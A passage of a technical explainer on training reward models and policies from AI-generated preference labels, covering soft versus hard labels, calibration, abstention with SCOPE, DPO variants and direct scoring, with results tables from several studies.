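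Reinforcement learning used ten times as many different pairs as supervised fine-tuning, so either the method or the data could explain a difference in their results. To separate the two, Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen with the 5,000 pairs that had ten votes each. Qwen did worse than when trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, so for a fixed number of votes, it was better to collect them on more pairs.

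The trained models were also less sensitive to order. The share of pairs on which the model made the same choice in both orders rose from 80% to 89% for Gemma and from 65% to 90% for Qwen. Li and colleagues had trained the models on every pair in both orders. Swapping the order still changed the probability by about 0.10 on average and changed roughly one choice in ten, although they describe the bias as nearly eliminated.

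The main weakness is that Gemini cast all the votes, for both training and the test. It voted in seven roles, such as a safety advocate, an arts critic and an everyday user, with extra weight on the everyday user. The trained models may have learned how Gemini simulates human disagreement, and the table can't show whether real people split in the same way.

The tests against real people are less direct. On 1,000 PandaLM pairs with three human annotators each, the Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority on 73.2%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues give no result for the untrained Gemma on these pairs, so the gain from training is unknown. They also used versions of Qwen to predict how often people would prefer Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 over 900 prompts. The actual rate was 43.4%. The trained models came closer than the untrained one, and the best was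 off by 6.8 points. Neither test shows whether people split 60 to 40 on the pairs labelled 0.60, because both check only winners or averages.

### Abstaining on uncertain pairs

A developer can accept only the labels that are likely to be right, instead of correcting every probability. The obvious way to aim for at most 10% errors is to accept labels with confidence above 0.90. When Badshah and colleagues did this with token probabilities on MT-Bench, 18% to 25% of the accepted labels were wrong, depending on the model.

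Their own method, SCOPE, starts by averaging the labeller's probabilities for X over both orders. It converts the average p into an uncertainty score, the entropy

s = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

which is highest at p = 0.5. The kitten pair, with readings of 0.70 and 0.40, averages 0.55 and so comes out as highly uncertain. With only two options, entropy ranks pairs in exactly the same order as the distance of p from 0.5, so the formula itself adds nothing. The useful step is the averaging, which pulls p towards 0.5 whenever the two orders disagree.

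The developer then sets an error limit α and uses human-labelled pairs to find the highest uncertainty that is still acceptable. A threshold qualifies if the labelled pairs it accepts satisfy

number of errors ≤ α × number accepted − 1

A threshold qualifies if it accepts at most αn − 1 errors, where n is the number of labelled pairs it accepts. At α = 0.10, that allows 9 errors among 100 accepted pairs and 4 among 50. Subtracting 1 leaves a safety margin for the next, unseen pair. If no threshold qualifies, the labeller abstains on every pair. This always happens with fewer than 10 labelled pairs at α = 0.10, or fewer than 20 at α = 0.05.

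Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 pairs from each dataset. They used half to set the threshold and half to measure the result, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The table shows the error rate when the model labels every pair after seeing it in only one order, and the share of pairs SCOPE accepted at a limit of 10%.

| Labeller | MT-Bench, errors | MT-Bench, accepted | RewardBench, errors | RewardBench, accepted | Chatbot Arena, errors | Chatbot Arena, accepted |
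|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% | 24.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

The average error rate among the accepted pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. With a stricter error limit of 5%, the method accepted only 1.8% of MT-Bench pairs for the smallest model and 7.2% for the largest.

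For comparison, Badshah and colleagues also took token probabilities from one order and chose the threshold by the observed error rate alone, without the safety margin. For Qwen2.5-7B, this method accepted only 10.2% of MT-Bench pairs, against 24.6% for SCOPE, and exceeded the error limit. A safety margin can only reduce the number of accepted pairs, so SCOPE's higher figure must come from averaging the two orders.

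Abstention requires only that the labeller be wrong more often on uncertain pairs than on confident ones, so its probabilities needn't be calibrated. Temperature scaling the averaged probabilities would leave the accepted pairs unchanged, because it keeps the pairs in the same order of confidence. A labeller with an AUROC near 0.5 is useless for abstention, however low its ECE.

SCOPE's guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from the same pool. The experiments met this assumption by design, since both halves came from the same dataset. The assumption may fail if the developer sets the threshold on chat data and then labels code, or if the model that writes the responses changes during training.

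The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible labelled samples and new pairs. With any one sample, the error rate can exceed the limit. It can also be 5% on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones. A developer who needs a limit for each kind of prompt has to set a separate threshold for each, using human labels for that kind.

Badshah and colleagues removed pairs that people had rated as ties, so the guarantee applies only to pairs with a winner. Real collections contain ties, for which the method has no correct answer. As with agreement, an accepted label also counts as wrong when the one annotator who judged the pair held the minority view. A strict limit therefore removes contested pairs as well as those that are difficult for the labeller.

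The developer can send the rejected pairs to human annotators or to a stronger labeller. Using the new human labels to update the threshold would void the guarantee, because they cover only low-confidence pairs and so aren't a random sample of the pool. To update the threshold and keep the guarantee, the developer also has to have people label a fresh random sample of all the pairs.

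## Training on preference probabilities

A developer can use a pair's preference probability in training to set a target for the reward model's scores, to weight the pair, or to decide whether to keep the pair in the dataset. Rounding the probability to a hard label keeps only which response was preferred.

### The score gap behind each label

For the kitten pair, the target gap between the two scores was 0.85, the log-odds of its label of 0.70. The same rule gives the target for any label p:

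Δ = log(p/(1 − p))

| Label | Target gap | Slope of the loss when the scores are equal | Largest possible fall in the loss | Change in the policy's odds at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.10 | 0.02 | × 2.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | −0.30 | 0.19 | × 16 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.49 | 0.64 | × 9,801 |

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 whatever the label. With a label of 0.60, the best possible score gap lowers the loss by only 0.02, so training on that pair does little to teach the model what distinguishes the two responses. With a label of 0.99, the best gap lowers the loss by about 30 times as much. Labels near 0.5 matter mainly when the reward model has already scored two similar responses far apart, because training on them then pulls the scores back together.

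Reinforcement learning turns score gaps into behaviour. The model in training, usually called the policy, earns the reward model's score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to a response, the best policy under this objective satisfies

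π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × e^(Δ/β)

The last column of the table shows the factor e^(Δ/β). If a labeller returns 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.80, the factor rises from 16 to 9,801, and the policy produces the favoured kind of response almost every time. Training normally stops well before the policy reaches this optimum, but it moves the policy in the same direction. This fits the extreme responses that Bai and colleagues saw before they clamped their labels.

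If a labeller exaggerates all its log-odds by the same factor, it does less harm than it appears from the table, because multiplying β by that factor restores the original policy. This correction doesn't work if the reward model is also trained on human labels, because a single β rescales both kinds of label. It also fails if the labeller gives 0.99 to both obvious and close pairs, because the labels no longer distinguish them.

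### Conflicting results on soft and hard labels

Without rationales, Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, though they gave no figures. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had trouble with soft labels in *RLCD*. Their own method needs no labeller. It prompts a model once for a good response and once for a bad one, for example with the words "harmless response" and "harmful response", and gives the response to the first prompt a hard label as the winner. For comparison, they rebuilt Bai and colleagues' procedure using pretrained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B as labellers, with no solved examples in the prompt. They tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The table shows the results for helpfulness.

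| Source of the labels | Type | Accuracy | Average probability of the human choice | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B as labeller | soft | 60.6% | 0.508 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-30B as labeller | soft | 66.2% | 0.551 | 0.66 |
| Contrasting prompts, 7B | hard | 64.4% | 0.601 | 0.85 |
| Contrasting prompts, 30B | hard | 66.7% | 0.628 | 0.88 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes a reward model has the same confidence c in every choice. If the model is right on a share a of pairs, the average probability it gives the human choice is ac + (1 − a)(1 − c), which can be solved for c. By this estimate, LLaMA-7B's labels produced an underconfident reward model, with a confidence of 0.54 in choices that were right 61% of the time. LLaMA-30B's soft labels produced a nearly calibrated model, and the hard labels produced overconfident ones.

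LLaMA-7B's labels expressed weak preferences to begin with. In one pair from the harmlessness task, both responses helped a user spread an insult, and the model gave one of them a preference probability of 0.58. About 60% of its labels showed a weaker preference than that.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second policy on LLaMA-7B's labels rounded to 0 or 1. They never compared it directly with the soft-label policy, but they had GPT-4 compare each with the RLCD policy on 1,000 examples per task. A lower figure means that the policy trained on LLaMA-7B's labels did better.

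| Task | RLCD's wins against soft labels | RLCD's wins against hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 71.3% |

Rounding helped only on story outlines. The other differences are within sampling error, so weak preferences can't have been the labeller's main problem. Rounding strengthens right and wrong preferences alike, and many of LLaMA-7B's were wrong. On harmlessness, its reward model matched the human choice on only 35.6% of pairs, well below chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model may lean towards the worse response because the question contains the word "harmful". They also tuned the KL penalty separately for each method, which may have partly offset the weakness of the soft labels.

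Calibration could still explain why the two studies' results differ. If a labeller's probabilities match the real frequencies, rounding discards the difference between close and clear pairs, so soft labels should work better. If the labeller is underconfident but usually right, its soft labels set targets that are too small, and rounding may help. If it is so overconfident that nearly every label is close to 0 or 1, rounding makes little difference. Bai and colleagues suspected that good calibration explained their result. LLaMA-7B was far smaller than their labeller and was given no solved examples.

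Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would use one labeller and one set of pairs to train three policies, one on the raw soft labels, one on the same labels after temperature scaling, and one on hard labels. If calibration is the reason, scaling should remove most of any advantage that hard labels have over the raw soft ones.

### Soft labels in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but its loss contains an implied score gap. The gap measures how much training has raised the model's preference for response 1 over response 2:

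h = β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

With a hard label, DPO minimises −log σ(h). A variant called conservative DPO puts the soft label into the cross-entropy loss, with h in place of Δ:

L = −[p log σ(h) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(h))]

The target for h is again the label's log-odds. With β = 0.1, the model meets the target for a label of 0.80 by raising the odds of response 1 over response 2 by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Small changes in many token probabilities can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long response is their product.

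*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of the label. It replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses, π(y₁)^p × π(y₂)^(1−p), and the loser's with the reverse, π(y₁)^(1−p) × π(y₂)^p. In the difference between their logarithms, each response's log-probability keeps a factor of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and the loss becomes

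L = −log σ((2p − 1)h)

The label now weights the pair, and the loss has no target gap. The weight is 0.98 for a label of 0.99, 0.2 for 0.60 and zero for 0.50. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes response 1 above response 2 at different gaps when the label is 0.60.

| Gap h | Hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
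| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 |

Conservative DPO stops at a gap of 0.41 and pushes back beyond it. Geometric averaging keeps pushing gently in the same direction.

The researchers compared the losses by training PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three sizes, on labels from the largest, PaLM 2-L. Most labels on the standard datasets were between 0.95 and 1, so to get more moderate ones, they paired the winning responses from those datasets with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also built about 60,000 pairs of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. Removing every plan pair with a label of 0.8 or more left a "Skewed" set of about 30,000. The table shows how often each trained model's response beat one from PaLM 2-L.

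| Training data | Hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Conservative DPO did worse than hard labels on every dataset except the summaries, and it did worst where moderate labels were most common. Geometric averaging beat hard labels by 2 to 3 points throughout. PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect a closer fit to that model's preferences.

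The failure of conservative DPO is surprising because it was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the labeller would prefer. The paper attributes the failure to a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, most of the training data lay around two peaks, one of them in a region of low reward. Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but the policy built from its scores still chose the low-reward peak most often. The score gaps were correct but too small to outweigh how common the low-reward actions were in the data. The mismatch depends partly on β, because a weaker KL penalty would amplify the same gaps.

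β also complicates the comparison between hard labels and geometric averaging. Since the weight 2p − 1 shrinks the gap, geometric averaging needs a larger β, and on the plans it did best at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for hard labels. A developer who switches between these losses has to tune β again.

Hard labels are still in use for DPO, for example in the 2026 models LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM v2.

### Discarding uncertain and inconsistent pairs

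Removing the close pairs matters most with hard labels, because soft labels already keep the scores of such pairs close together. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained on hard labels in 2025, so they had good reason to drop pairs with similar scores.

A developer who has only written verdicts can instead drop the pairs whose winner changes with the order, which may remove more than half the data if the labeller has a strong position bias. Either filter changes the mix of training data. Suppose half the pairs are about code and half are ordinary chat, and the labeller's verdict changes with the order on 40% of the code pairs and 10% of the chat pairs. After filtering, code makes up 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45) = 40% of the data. The developer can restore the balance by labelling more code pairs or by giving the remaining ones more weight, but neither step recovers the close comparisons that the filter removed.

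Filtering pairs by correctness removes unreliable labels, but it also favours easy prompts, so the problems on which the model most needs to improve contribute the least data. In *HRLAIF*, Li and colleagues collected nine responses to each prompt, which make 36 pairs, and did not train on pairs in which both answers were wrong. A mathematics problem with eight correct answers can keep all 36 pairs. One with three correct answers keeps at most 21, one with a single correct answer keeps 8, and one with no correct answers keeps none.

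The value of close pairs depends on the labeller. Yang and colleagues argue that close pairs would normally be useful for training a classifier, but may be better avoided if nobody can label them accurately. They use contrasting prompts to produce pairs that are further apart. When LLaMA-7B generated the data, human evaluators clearly preferred the policy trained on these pairs to one trained on LLaMA-7B's own labels for ordinary pairs. With LLaMA-30B, they rated the two policies almost equally. The policies differed in both their pairs and the source of their labels, but the pattern suggests that a stronger labeller can get useful information from closer pairs.

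A policy can also learn a shortcut from clear pairs. In early tests, the policy trained on contrasting pairs soon began most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts.

The Skewed plans test the opposite filter, which removes the confident pairs. Hard-label DPO improved slightly without them, from 83.2% to 84.8%, a difference of only 14 of the 861 test prompts. IPO, a related method that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error, fell from 56.2% to 47.6%. Moderate labels can therefore be enough to train a good policy, but the result depends on the loss.

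### Whether better labels give better policies

Lee and colleagues replaced a simple question in the labeling prompt with detailed criteria and a request for a rationale. The labels' agreement with human preferences rose by less than two points, and the reward model became less accurate. Even so, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time over those from the policy trained using the simpler prompt.

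The preference may be due to more confident labels rather than the higher agreement. A rationale usually also pushes the labels towards 0 or 1, which widens the target gaps. With the same KL penalty in both runs, wider gaps alone could have moved the second policy further from its starting point. A developer could test this by rescaling both sets of labels to the same average confidence before training.

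A larger change in agreement had a smaller effect. Lee and colleagues also trained policies on human labels and on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model:

| Source of the labels | Agreement | Reward model accuracy | Wins against the starting model | Wins after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2, largest | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, smallest | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

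One labeller's agreement was 15 points lower than the other's, yet the policies did equally well after accounting for length. A reward model can apparently learn a useful general direction from labels with many errors, as long as the errors don't all point the same way. The evaluations are also noisy. In the experiment with the two prompts, the policy with the detailed prompt beat the starting model 67% of the time, compared with the earlier 71%, although the labels came from the same labeller and prompt.

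Accuracy on held-out pairs is an incomplete measure of a reward model. It measures only which response scores higher, but the size of the gap also affects how the policy is trained. The held-out pairs also come from older models, and the policy's responses become less like them during training. On harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% against 69.7%). However, people judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with the AI-label reward model, compared with 76% from the policy trained with the human-label one.

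Labelling errors do more damage when they favour the same kind of answer. The basic labels in *HRLAIF* favoured detailed and attractive answers over correct ones, and were right on 58.6% of the checked pairs, compared with 68.4% for the improved labels. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and code had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the basic labels but stayed at 47.3 with the improved ones. Preference comparisons alone would not have revealed this loss of correct answers, because human evaluators chose the policy trained on basic labels over the starting model slightly more often than they chose the one trained on improved labels (58.1% against 56.9%).

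Li and colleagues also ran the improved version without its extra harmful prompts. Its best average test score was 47.8, compared with 47.1 for the basic labels. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the extra prompts, but it was small when each version used its best checkpoint. The main benefit of the better labels was that longer training did less damage.

Better labels also didn't always help on the tasks they covered. The labels for mathematics became much more accurate, but evaluators found 25% of mathematics responses satisfactory both before training and after training on either the basic or the improved labels. On multiple-choice questions, the share rose from 60% to 75% with the improved labels and fell to 55% with the basic ones. Each category had only 20 prompts, so the rise was three responses and the fall was one.

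### Using an expected score as the reward

A developer can also drop the preference labels and have the labeller score each response during reinforcement learning. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the reward comes from the expected score on a scale of 1 to 10:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the labeller gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the expected score is 7.1. The developer then rescales the scores to lie between −1 and 1. A linear rescaling turns 7.1 into 0.36.

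Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeller to save compute. They compared direct scoring with a reward model trained on the same model's preference labels. People preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpful dialogue, the policy beat its starting model 66% of the time, even though the labeller and the starting model were identical.

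Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring does better partly because it avoids the errors introduced when a reward model learns to imitate the labeller. They also suggest that a reward model trained on pairs from an early version of the policy goes stale as the policy changes, while the labeller doesn't depend on those pairs. The experiment can't show how much each reason contributed. The labeller also answers a different question under each method, and position bias can't arise when it scores one response at a time.

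However, score gaps no longer correspond to preference probabilities. After linear rescaling, expected scores of 8 and 6 differ by 0.44, which in a reward model would mean a preference probability of 0.61. The method doesn't ensure that people prefer the first response 61% of the time, so the developer has to choose the reward scale and KL penalty by experiment. The bounded range does limit the damage from an overconfident labeller, because the rescaled scores of two responses can differ by at most 2.

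Direct scoring with a large labeller also takes much more compute. A labeller that compares pairs runs once for each dataset, and a small reward model then scores the policy's responses during training. With direct scoring, the labeller has to process every one of those responses itself.
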